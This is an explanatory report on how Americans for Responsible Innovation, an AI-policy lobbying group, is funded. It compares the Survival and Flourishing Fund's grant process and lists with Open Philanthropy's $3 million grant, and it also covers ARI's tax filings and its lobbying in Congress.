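# The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy and the funding of Americans for Responsible Innovation

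## What are Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington nonprofit that advocates for federal rules on artificial intelligence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises donations to projects concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, and AI policy groups are among the regular recipients. SFF's published lists of recommendations, covering 2019 to 2026, include no grant to ARI, although ARI looks like the sort of organisation SFF would support. How much we can conclude from this depends on how SFF works and what its lists record. ARI does have a major backer from the same philanthropic community, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which it names among its supporters.

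### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023 and launched it publicly in March 2024. Carson, the president, represented northeastern Oklahoma in the House as a Democrat from 2001 to 2005. He later held senior civilian posts at the Defense Department under Barack Obama, including under secretary of the Army. He then ran the University of Tulsa until May 2025, when he left to focus on ARI. Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, is the executive director.

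Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes its mission in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* as helping US policymakers build a framework for governing new technology "that protects the public from harm while continuing to foster innovation". It works with both parties on present harms, national security and future risks. Its ten principles include something for each party, such as maintaining America's lead and avoiding regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator.

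ARI is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation under the US tax code. An ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), risks its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its work, but a 501(c)(4) can spend its whole budget on lobbying for its cause. Donors cannot deduct gifts to ARI from their taxable income, as they could with gifts to a charity, so giving a dollar to ARI costs an American in a high tax bracket noticeably more than giving a dollar to a think tank with charitable status.

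ARI also refuses money from for-profit corporations and non-US entities, and it operates independently of its donors. The rule on corporations excludes the AI companies whose products ARI wants Congress to regulate, but not individuals who made their fortunes in technology. It is unclear how the rule on non-US entities would apply to Tallinn. He is Estonian, but "entities" usually means organisations, and SFF can route his money through an account at an American community foundation.

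### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a California charity that passed Tallinn's donations on to other charities. BERI announced that it would hand this work to other teams, with Andrew Critch, a mathematician and BERI co-founder, overseeing the change. Critch set up SFF with Tallinn's support, and in 2019 BERI gave it its first funding, about $2 million that had come from Tallinn. SFF distributed $2.01 million in the last round of 2019, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. It expects $63.64 million for the main round of 2026, which is now funded by both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy.

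SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects applications, finds people to judge them and advises donors where to give. The money is mostly the donors' own, but SFF also keeps a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the account holder recommends gifts) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In 2019 that account funded every grant on SFF's list. Since 2021 the listed sources have been outside donors, nearly always Tallinn. A related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, develops the software and handles some of the payments.

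SFF publishes recommendations, which become grants only when the donor pays them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) cautions that Tallinn might not complete some of the listed grants if the logistics are too difficult, and that other recommendations might be added later. At the time of the announcement, recipients had received $6.15 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025. Another $9.71 million depended on their raising money elsewhere, and the rest was awaiting payment.

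Entries can also change later. The announcement gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, $1,607,000, of which $1,392,000 was conditional on outside donations. SFF's running list now marks the whole sum as conditional. Some recommendations have no donor. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists suggestions for other donors who might give beyond what Tallinn was funding.

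### How the S-Process works

SFF's main method for allocating money is the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Its software simulates where the money would go if Tallinn delegated different shares of it to different advisers. A round takes six to eight months.

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund start with a form, open all year, that serves as both an application to the next round and a request for fast funding. The fund's 2026 rules require a nonprofit to have charity status or work under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money on a project's behalf. This seems to be an obstacle for a 501(c)(4) like ARI, but earlier rounds did not exclude such groups. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another 501(c)(4), is listed in 2024 and 2025 as the direct recipient of the grants recommended for it.

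Speculation Grants are the faster way to get money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 "Speculators" had budgets averaging around $500,000 each as of February 2025, and any one of them could approve a grant, in principle within a week of the request. A Speculation Grant also guarantees that an application is eligible for the funding round, and more than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can also add an application to the round manually, but they rarely do.

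SFF later counts the advance against the main recommendation. If an organisation has already received Y dollars and the round's recommendation is Z, SFF recommends a further max(0, Z − Y), so the organisation ends up with the larger of the two. The Secure AI Project, an AI policy group, received a $520,000 Speculation Grant in 2025 and then a recommendation of $383,000. Under the rule it keeps the $520,000, but SFF's running list shows $383,000, so the listed figure is not always what an organisation received.

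Speculators have a reason to pick grants that the evaluators will value, because those who don't will have less to give next time. Suppose a Speculator starts with $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant. Based on the evaluators' estimates, that grant is worth $33,000 at the end of the round, measured against the best dollar anyone gave in the round. Tallinn decides the total amount for refilling the Speculators' budgets. If it is three times the total value of their grants, this Speculator gets back $99,000, which, added to the remaining $150,000, makes a new budget of $249,000.

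The evaluators, called Recommenders, numbered twelve in 2025 and included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. For each application, a Recommender specifies a marginal utility function, which estimates how much good one more dollar would do given what the organisation would already have. In earlier rounds, three settings defined the function's curve: the value u(0) of the first dollar, the amount m at which a further dollar would be worth nothing, and how much the curve bends between those points. If the curve is a straight line, the value of the next dollar after x dollars is u(0) × (1 − x/m). For example, if m is $1 million, the next dollar after $500,000 is valued at half as much as the first. Recommenders debate these estimates and revise them during the round.

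Tallinn, as the funder, draws the same kind of curve for each Recommender, showing how much he values giving that Recommender one more dollar to allocate. The software then allocates the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in earlier rounds. At each step, the money goes to the Recommender whose next dollar Tallinn values most, and then to the application that Recommender most values funding further, given the application's current funding.

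The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders do not vote on applications. The fund designed its process so that one enthusiastic Recommender who has enough of Tallinn's confidence can secure a recommendation for an application that all the others rate at zero. In 2025, Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received a recommendation of $667,000 even though at least two Recommenders publicly disowned it.

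SFF divides the Recommenders into three tracks, as it did in 2024 (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*). In 2025, six sat on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track, which covers ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and three on the Fairness Track, which covers ways AI could help people with little power. Applicants can flag their work for either specialised track, but all Recommenders may evaluate every eligible application, and in 2025 they worked outside their own tracks so often that the labels lost much of their meaning. The Freedom Track's Recommenders directed $13.99 million, compared with an advance estimate of $2 million to $4 million. Those on the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million.

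The thirteenth participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, is a simulated evaluator whose utility functions average those of all the real ones, giving each equal influence. It favours applications with broad support, which partly offsets the influence of the enthusiasts. Of the $919,000 for FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, $676,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and only $63,000 from the Main Track.

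Since 2025, applicants have also been able to receive part of their funding as a matching pledge, under which the funder matches outside donations up to a set sum. The applicant picks the rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, chose the lowest rate for a pledge of $696,000, so it would have to raise $2,784,000 elsewhere to collect all of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains how the algorithm rewards applicants for accepting such terms. The software estimates the value of an organisation's funding with the outside dollars included, divides it by the value without them, and multiplies every Recommender's curve for that organisation by the result. An applicant with no pledge gets a multiplier of 1. The pledges are not legally binding, and Tallinn can still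 decline to pay if SFF's checks find a problem.

Tallinn makes the final decisions and can adjust the software's figures before settling the amounts he intends to give. He can also use what he has learned in a round to make grants that the S-Process did not endorse.

### A worked example: the AI Policy Institute

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group best known for polling Americans about AI, is one of the closer comparisons to ARI on SFF's lists. SFF's 2025 recommendation for the group breaks down as follows.

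| Source of the recommendation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Main Track | $958,000 |
| Freedom Track | $584,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $93,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,635,000** |

The institute received the second-largest sum on the published list, although the three Fairness Track Recommenders directed nothing to it. Most of the money came from people on the other two tracks who rated it highly, and little came from the average of all the Recommenders' views. One would expect this pattern from a process designed to favor enthusiasm.

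A Speculator had already awarded the institute $200,000, and SFF counted that sum as part of the $1,635,000. That left $1,435,000 for Tallinn to pay after the round, none of it as a matching pledge. The receiving charity on the list is The Hack Foundation, the institute's fiscal sponsor, so the payment would appear in tax filings under that name.

### The Initiative Committee

The institute had already received SFF support in 2024. That year's S-Process round recommended $142,000 for it, and the Initiative Committee, a small group that SFF set up the same year, recommended another $300,000. The committee hosts discussions among Tallinn, Critch and Eric Rogstad, another SFF adviser, while two to five anonymous voters approve or reject each grant.

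The committee does not accept applications. Its members approach people and organisations they think could advance their priorities, and offer either general support or money for a project the committee has devised. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides an email address for messages to the committee but does not promise to read them.

The committee's 28 listed grants for 2024 total about $16.6 million, not much less than the $19.86 million of that year's main S-Process round. The largest, $4 million, went to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund received $1 million. The committee's public list has no entries after 2024.

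## Did the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommend a grant to ARI?

ARI does not appear in any of SFF's published lists. The entries for 2024 and 2025 add up to the totals that SFF announced, so an unlisted recommendation in those rounds is unlikely. The lists are less reliable for early grants to applicants that SFF later turned down, and they omit most of what Tallinn gives on his own.

### The lists, round by round

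ARI is not in the combined table of grants for SFF's second round of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) expected that round to distribute $21.29 million, including $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a faster programme with its own evaluators and Tallinn as its largest funder. The round came very early for ARI, which was only months old when Carson and Gastfriend (2024) launched it publicly on March 6 in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*.

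Lightspeed recommended $250,000 for the general support of a similarly named "Campaign for Responsible AI", which the table also lists as the receiving charity. The table gives no address, officers or tax number for the campaign, and nothing in it connects the campaign with ARI. The dates count somewhat against a connection, because habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* set a deadline months before ARI's founding in late 2023. They don't rule one out, since founders sometimes apply before they have settled on a name. Without a record that identifies the campaign, it would be a mistake to count the $250,000 as a grant to ARI.

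The 2024 round took place in the second half of the year, after ARI's public launch, so it is the first in which ARI's absence means much. SFF recommended $19.01 million across 80 entries, none of them for ARI. SFF also ran a hardware round that year, worth about $4.1 million, for mechanisms built into AI chips to govern how people use them. An organisation that lobbies Congress would not have suited that round. The Initiative Committee's 28 grants for 2024 don't include ARI.

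In 2025 SFF recommended $34.33 million across 88 entries, again with none for ARI. The 2026 Main Round lists 115 entries and $63.64 million in expected funding, and ARI is not among them either. SFF also announced three themed rounds for 2026, but by mid-November its site had results only for the Main Round. The site also shows no Initiative Committee grants for 2025 or 2026. The committee may have made none, or SFF may not have posted them.

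SFF has also published suggestions for other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) used the Recommenders' estimates to simulate where another $5 million or $10 million would have gone. SFF did the same for 2025 with $5 million and $15 million.

These lists include organisations that narrowly missed a recommendation. For example, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence received no recommendation in 2025, but it would have received $510,000 if Tallinn had added $15 million. ARI is not listed as a receiving charity in either year. However, SFF left out sums under $100,000 unless they were at least 10% of what the organisation had requested.

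### What the lists could miss

SFF cautions that its announcements show "most" of the final recommendations, but its published totals make an omission unlikely. The 80 entries for 2024 add up to $19.01 million and the 88 entries for 2025 to $34.33 million, matching the totals SFF gives for everything it recommended. Any recommendation missing from the lists would have to be missing from those totals too. SFF also warned that it might add entries later, but its running list for 2025 still has the same 88 recipients, a few of them under new names.

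The 2026 entries total about $63.1 million, roughly $0.5 million less than the expected total. Speculation Grants probably explain the difference. In 2024 and 2025, SFF's expected totals exceeded its recommendations by $0.85 million and $0.59 million, because some organisations had already received more in advance than SFF later recommended for them.

The announcements could still omit a Speculation Grant to ARI. Seven listed recipients account for the whole excess in 2024, and seven account for it in 2025, so the totals don't include applicants who received a Speculation Grant but no recommendation. The announcements don't list those applicants either. ARI could have been one of them, though there is no evidence that it was. Many Speculation Grants are also small. In 2024, a large share of those listed were for $10,000 or $20,000.

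The running list also omits the first of Lightspeed's two instalments. It shows $23,000 for the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli nonprofit, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a total of $339,900. The Campaign for Responsible AI received all its money in the first instalment, so it appears in the announcement but not on the running list.

Tallinn's giving outside SFF could include much more unlisted money. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) puts his 2024 grants at $51 million. SFF expected its main round to distribute $19.86 million that year, the Initiative Committee's list comes to about $16.6 million, and Tallinn's part of the hardware round was about $2.7 million. SFF's 2024 lists therefore leave out roughly $12 million, or nearly a quarter of his giving. The estimate is rough because Tallinn may have paid some grants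 in a different year from when SFF listed them.

Some of Tallinn's direct gifts appear on SFF's pages. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT before the round ended, while the S-Process recommended $223,000. SFF noted the larger gift because the group was also in the round. SFF would have had no reason to list a gift to an organisation outside the round, and Tallinn's own philanthropy page is the place to check for one. ARI's list of supporters includes neither Tallinn nor SFF.

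A grant could also have gone to an affiliate of ARI. ARI's 2024 tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofit filings, lists a debt of $110,283 to Center for Responsible Innovation Ltd. The donation site Every.org describes the Center as a Washington organisation focused on science and technology that obtained nonprofit status in 2024. The similar names and the debt suggest that the two are affiliated. SFF's running list doesn't name the Center either, as an organisation or as a receiving charity.

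A grant to ARI could be listed under a fiscal sponsor's name, but SFF normally lists the project too, so ARI's name would have to be missing from both columns.

Tax filings are of limited help. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, puts contributions to ARI for 2023 at $500,100, and the 2024 return shows expenses of $2.59 million, but a 501(c)(4) can keep its donors' names out of its public returns. The filings of American charities that make grants are more informative because they name the larger recipients, but they list a grant from a donor-advised fund as a gift from the charity that holds the account, without naming the person who recommended it.

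### AI policy groups that SFF did support

SFF has recommended large sums for groups that try to influence AI policy, including the six in the table, so its priorities do not explain ARI's absence.

| Organisation | 2024 round | Initiative Committee, 2024 | 2025 round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $1,000,000 | $772,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $300,000 | $1,635,000 |
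| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | – | $777,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | – | $516,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | – | – |
| Secure AI Project | – | – | $383,000 |

These recommendations total about $8 million. The six groups received 14% of the money in the 2024 round and 12% in the 2025 round. The groups vary considerably. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit, the Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning think tank, and Encode began as a youth movement. ARI, a bipartisan lobbying group led by a former congressman, would not have been unusual among them.

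The amounts depended heavily on which Recommenders took an interest. In 2024 the Main Track supplied $1,508,000 of the Action Fund's $1,621,000. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that track's members included Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The AI Policy Institute's $142,000 that year came entirely from the Freedom Track, where Zvi Mowshowitz was one of three Recommenders. In 2025 Mowshowitz was again on the Freedom Track, which supplied $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 and $331,000 of the Secure AI Project's $383,000. These figures are for whole tracks, so they don't show how Mowshowitz or anyone else rated a particular group.

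Across both rounds, the Fairness Track's Recommenders directed only $19,000 to these six organisations, all of it to the Secure AI Project.

In 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation was the only one of the six on the Main Round list, with $1,039,000. ARI's absence that year is therefore less informative than its absence in 2024 or 2025, because most of its closest peers were missing too. SFF's 2026 eligibility rules may have kept out the Action Fund, which lacks charity status, but they cannot explain the absence of the AI Policy Institute, which has a fiscal sponsor. SFF still supported advocacy that year, recommending almost $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems.

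### Why might ARI be missing?

The simplest possibility is that ARI never applied. SFF doesn't publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so outsiders can't confirm this from its lists. SFF lets Recommenders publish their own scores only if they respect applicants' privacy, which makes it harder to learn of a rejected application from those scores.

The Initiative Committee takes no applications, so not applying would not explain why it did not support ARI. In 2024 its members supported two other American AI policy groups, the Action Fund and the AI Policy Institute. They might have considered ARI and preferred other groups, or never considered it. ARI was new that year, and the committee made only 28 grants, in fields that included journalism, statistics and encrypted messaging.

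ARI may instead have applied and received no recommendation. Under the S-Process, that would be a somewhat stronger negative judgment than a rejection by majority vote, because it would mean that ARI lacked even one sufficiently influential champion, at least at the level of funding available. The lists of further opportunities also make a near miss less likely. A group just below the line in 2025 would probably have received some of an extra $15 million, as the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence did.

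A Recommender could have thought highly of ARI's work and still ranked it low, because Recommenders take an organisation's existing funds into account and may prefer a group with less money. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years.

ARI's rule against money from non-US entities might also have kept it away from the fund, if ARI applies the rule to individuals such as Tallinn. Longterm Wiki paraphrases the rule as a ban on "non-US funding", which would cover him, but that reference site is machine-generated, so its wording is weak evidence of what ARI intends.

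A donor-advised fund would make the rule easier to satisfy, because the American charity that holds the account legally owns the money in it. ARI could accept a grant from such an account if the rule is read literally, but not if it is read more strictly to cover the money's original source.

A grant to ARI might take a different route, though. American tax law restricts what donor-advised funds can give to organisations that are not charities, and SFF's 2023 table lists the S-Process money for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), under Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company related to SFF. Initiative Committee grants normally go through this company too. If ARI were offered money that way, its ban on donations from for-profit corporations might matter more than Tallinn's nationality, depending on the company's legal status and on whether ARI treats it as the donor or as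 an intermediary.

ARI has a practical reason to be strict about foreign donations. ARI PAC's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that ARI has a political action committee, which raises money to spend on elections. US law bars foreign nationals from contributing to such committees, directly or indirectly. A lobbying group can keep foreign donations separate from its election work, but refusing them altogether is simpler and gives opponents less to attack.

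Dustin Moskovitz, the other funder of the 2026 round, is American, so the nationality rule cannot explain why ARI received no recommendation from his share. The requirement for charity status is a more plausible obstacle in that round. ARI might have been able to meet it by applying through the Center for Responsible Innovation, if the Center is a charity and is affiliated with ARI, but the Center is not on the 2026 list.

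## What did Open Philanthropy give ARI, and how do the two funders compare?

Open Philanthropy, unlike SFF, has published a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years for general support, which ARI can spend as it chooses. Open Philanthropy lists the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI but doesn't give a date or name the legal entity that paid. Tax data provide most of the missing details.

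### Who paid the $3 million, and when?

The money came from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) like ARI. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Cari Tuna as its president in 2024. The other directors included Dustin Moskovitz, Alexander Berger and Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile based on tax filings, shows a general support grant of $2,948,728 to ARI. It was the second-largest of the 29 grants listed for that year, and the next-largest grant for AI work was $400,000.

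Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but its labels seem to run a year ahead. It lists 29 grants totaling $16.8 million for "2025", and Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists the same number and total for 2024. Kindora's revenue and expense figures for the fund also match ProPublica's for the year ending in December 2024. The Action Fund therefore committed the money in 2024.

The odd amount is almost certainly the same $3 million. When a funder promises money over several years, it normally records slightly less than the full amount at first, because a dollar paid later is worth less today, and records the rest as time passes. Action Fund grants to two housing groups follow this pattern. California YIMBY has entries of $2,977,361 in one year and $22,639 in the next, which add up to $3,000,000. Open New York has $1,966,904 and then $33,096, which add up to $2,000,000. If ARI's grant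 follows the same pattern, a later return should show another $51,272.

ARI may not have received any of this money before 2025. According to Siviq, ARI ended 2024 with $3.1 million in unpaid grants and pledges. That is enough to include the whole Open Philanthropy grant, which would suggest that the Action Fund approved it late in the year. But ARI's public return omits donors' names, so other donors may have promised part of the $3.1 million.

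It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has renewed the grant. The Action Fund's latest return on ProPublica covers 2024, so it would not show a renewal in 2025 or 2026. ARI lists Coefficient Giving among its supporters under its new name, but it could have done so while the original two-year grant was still running.

### A second $3 million

Open Philanthropy also supported the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that seems to be affiliated with ARI and works on AI policy research, education and the promotion of AI-related issues. *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* records another $3 million over two years. Together, the two grants come to $6 million.

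The Center's grant is not among the Action Fund's 29 for 2024, so either a different Open Philanthropy entity paid it or the fund made it in another year. If the Center is a charity, this would be a common arrangement in Washington, in which a charity does research and education while a 501(c)(4) partner lobbies. However, ARI's 2024 return says it had no related organisations. For tax purposes, that mainly means organisations under common control, so the two could still share costs and staff. It would be wrong to treat the Center's $3 million as money for ARI's lobbying.

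### ARI's other supporters

Americans for Responsible Innovation names two other organisations that support it. Inclusive Abundance Action is an advocacy group in the "abundance" movement, which wants to make it easier to build and invent things. Omidyar Network is eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. The individual donors on ARI's list are Brad and Julie Carson, Eric Gastfriend and Caroline Mehl, and Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who co-created the program that became Google Docs.

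ARI gives no amounts for any of them. Its 2024 tax return adds only that someone donated publicly traded shares worth $20,382. Carson also worked at ARI about ten hours a week that year and took no salary from it.

ARI also says that Founders Pledge recommends it for donations. Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they make from selling their companies. Its grantee database, *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, lists the Center for Responsible Innovation and cites its policy research and coalition-building as reasons for support. The entry is evidence that the Center received funding, but it doesn't show whether ARI itself did.

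Founders Pledge's researchers usually spend around 20 days evaluating an organisation they end up recommending, according to its *Our approach to charity*. They consider the organisation's track record, team, future projects, cost-effectiveness, need for money and any due diligence concerns. They use a different process for riskier bets than for programmes they can test directly, and lobbying for AI legislation would presumably count as a riskier bet.

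### How much does ARI depend on Open Philanthropy?

ARI grew quickly between 2023 and 2024. It went from no employees to eight, according to Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, and its revenue rose more than tenfold, according to the returns reproduced by Siviq.

| | ARI, 2023 | ARI, 2024 | Center for Responsible Innovation, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $501,673 | $5,244,469 | $4,631,047 |
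| Expenses | $23,064 | $2,592,128 | $954,332 |
| Net assets at year end | $478,609 | $3,130,427 | $3,676,715 |

ARI uses accrual accounting, so it normally counts a firm pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it. If ARI counted the whole grant in 2024, Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of that year's revenue ($3,000,000 ÷ $5,244,469). The share is 56% using the Action Fund's discounted figure. The full grant equals 52% of the total contributions ARI received in 2023 and 2024 ($3,000,000 ÷ $5,735,682).

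The grant covers two years, and half of it, $1.5 million, would have paid for 58% of what ARI spent in 2024. The share for 2025 and 2026 would be lower if ARI kept growing, which seems likely since it had only just hired its staff.

On the same assumption, the other donors gave about $2.2 million in 2024, nearly enough to cover that year's expenses. But ARI finished the year with about $265,000 in cash and savings, enough for roughly five weeks' spending, and nearly all its net assets were pledges. If the Open Philanthropy grant made up most of those pledges, ARI could not easily have kept spending at its 2024 level without it.

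For the Center, $3 million would be 65% of 2024 revenue. This figure is shakier, because the grant might belong to a different year.

### Open Philanthropy and SFF compared

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses an algorithm and a changing panel of outside evaluators, called Recommenders, whereas Open Philanthropy's own programme staff investigate possible grants and make recommendations to donors. An organisation seeking money from Open Philanthropy therefore has to persuade specialists who may follow its work for years, while a Recommender who supports an applicant to SFF may not be on the panel the following year.

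Open Philanthropy's priorities are also narrower in one respect, since Coefficient Giving's current call for AI governance proposals excludes work that isn't likely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risks from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives its evaluators Tallinn's priorities as a guide but lets them support applications outside those priorities. ARI's agenda ranges from present harms to national security and could appeal to either funder, but Open Philanthropy would mainly judge the part that bears on catastrophic risk.

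Coefficient Giving's listing *Request for Proposals* suggests spending less than an hour on an initial expression of interest and says that replies typically take about three weeks. SFF's full rounds take months, though its Speculation Grants are quick. ARI may have received its Open Philanthropy grant by another route, since Open Philanthropy's staff can also approach organisations.

According to the same listing, typical grants are $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. ARI's grant of $1.5 million a year for two years is towards the top of that range. SFF has recommended similar annual amounts for the AI Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

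SFF's support is much less predictable, however, and neither group was on the 2026 Main Round list. A lobbying group that has to hire people and maintain relationships with congressional offices would probably prefer $3 million over two years to one large grant and an uncertain second one, even if the two grants would add up to the same amount.

SFF publishes more than Open Philanthropy about how it divides its money, including the amount each track contributed. Open Philanthropy's page on ARI has two sentences about the grant and one about ARI, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain there why its staff chose ARI over other groups. SFF doesn't publish reasons for most of its choices either.

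Both funders are willing to support organisations that lobby, but Open Philanthropy has a fund designed for it, the Action Fund. According to Grantable, recipients may use the Action Fund's money for direct lobbying, which targets officials, or grassroots lobbying, which encourages the public to contact them. Under SFF's 2026 eligibility rules, a nonprofit's grant would go to a charity and be subject to the limits on lobbying by charities. A grant from the Action Fund is therefore simpler and more useful for a group like ARI.

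### Moskovitz joins SFF's 2026 round

In 2024 the two funders drew on largely separate fortunes, but Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding SFF's 2026 Main Round. The entries on SFF's list add up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn, including matching pledges, and $29.0 million from Moskovitz, or 46% of the total. Tallinn is a funder of all 115 entries and Moskovitz of 70.

Moskovitz's money made a large difference to some policy groups. He accounted for $785,000 of the $1,039,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $480,000 of PauseAI Global's recommendation.

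An Open Philanthropy grant did not rule a group out for Moskovitz's money, so it can't by itself explain ARI's absence from the list. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety group that the Action Fund supported in 2024, was recommended $156,000 from Moskovitz. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which the Action Fund also supported in 2024, received only Tallinn's money from SFF in 2026, though.

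SFF's Recommenders still evaluated the applications, so Open Philanthropy's staff did not gain full control of a second budget. But a group with grants from both funders could now be receiving Moskovitz's money through both. Counting SFF and Open Philanthropy as two independent endorsements was reasonable in 2024. It is still reasonable as a count of evaluators' judgments, but no longer as a measure of how varied a group's donors are.

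### Does Open Philanthropy's money steer AI policy?

Critics worried about Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington before ARI launched publicly. In 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to researchers at think tanks that advise on AI.

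Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress might legislate on AI only once before moving on to other issues, which would make its choice of priorities especially important.

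Another complaint concerned commercial interests. Raji feared that licensing rules for advanced AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, since few other companies could comply. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky, a director of the Action Fund in the year it committed the money to ARI, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) made a similar complaint about organisations that warn of AI's harms.

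Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophic risks. He denied that money motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and give smaller developers an advantage, because their less dangerous systems would be exempt. Many AI experts disputed his claim about who would bear the cost of licensing, which depends heavily on where a law sets its threshold.

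ARI says it takes no money from for-profit corporations and is "run fully independently of our donors". The available records are limited but consistent with that statement. Open Philanthropy gave general support, so it did not pay for a particular bill or campaign, and ARI's 2024 return lists none of the Action Fund's directors as an officer or director. ARI also works on present harms, so Raji's objection is weaker against it than against a group concerned only with extinction.

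But a funder can have influence without giving instructions. It can choose groups whose views it already likes, and a group that gets more than half its revenue from one funder has reason to care what that funder thinks when the grant comes up for renewal. Coefficient Giving's focus on catastrophic risk gives ARI an incentive to keep working on the subject, even if its staff would have done so anyway. The ban on corporate money doesn't address this. Getting a larger share of revenue from other donors would do more to protect ARI's independence, and its returns for 2025 and 2026 should show whether it has found those donors.

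## What has ARI done in Congress?

ARI's most prominent work in Congress has been to oppose bans on state AI laws. In 2025 it campaigned against a ten-year ban, which the Senate rejected, and in 2026 it fought a narrower version. It has also backed bills on safety testing, research, deepfakes, chip exports and jobs, with less success. Many other groups wanted the same outcomes, so it is hard to measure how much ARI contributed.

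### How much does ARI spend on lobbying?

ARI's lobbying registration took effect on March 11, 2024, five days after its public launch. In a disclosure to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported lobbying expenses of $230,000 for July to September of that year. A full year at that rate would cost $920,000, a little over a third of ARI's total spending in 2024. Its two in-house lobbyists had both worked in the Senate, Douglass Calidas as chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Satya Thallam as chief economist of the homeland security committee.

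Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, puts ARI's total lobbying spending at $2.81 million from April 2024 to about early 2026. It also lists $980,000 for three outside firms, including $600,000 for Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. Groups with their own lobbyists normally include outside firms' fees in the expenses they report, so the $980,000 is probably part of the $2.81 million.

The site is not fully reliable, though. It describes the two lobbyists at a fourth firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, as newcomers with no experience in Congress, and suggests ARI was choosing technical expertise over connections. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* shows that both had worked for Senator Maria Cantwell and for the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cantwell is the senior Democrat and much AI legislation starts. ARI was hiring well-connected former staff, as most lobbying groups do.

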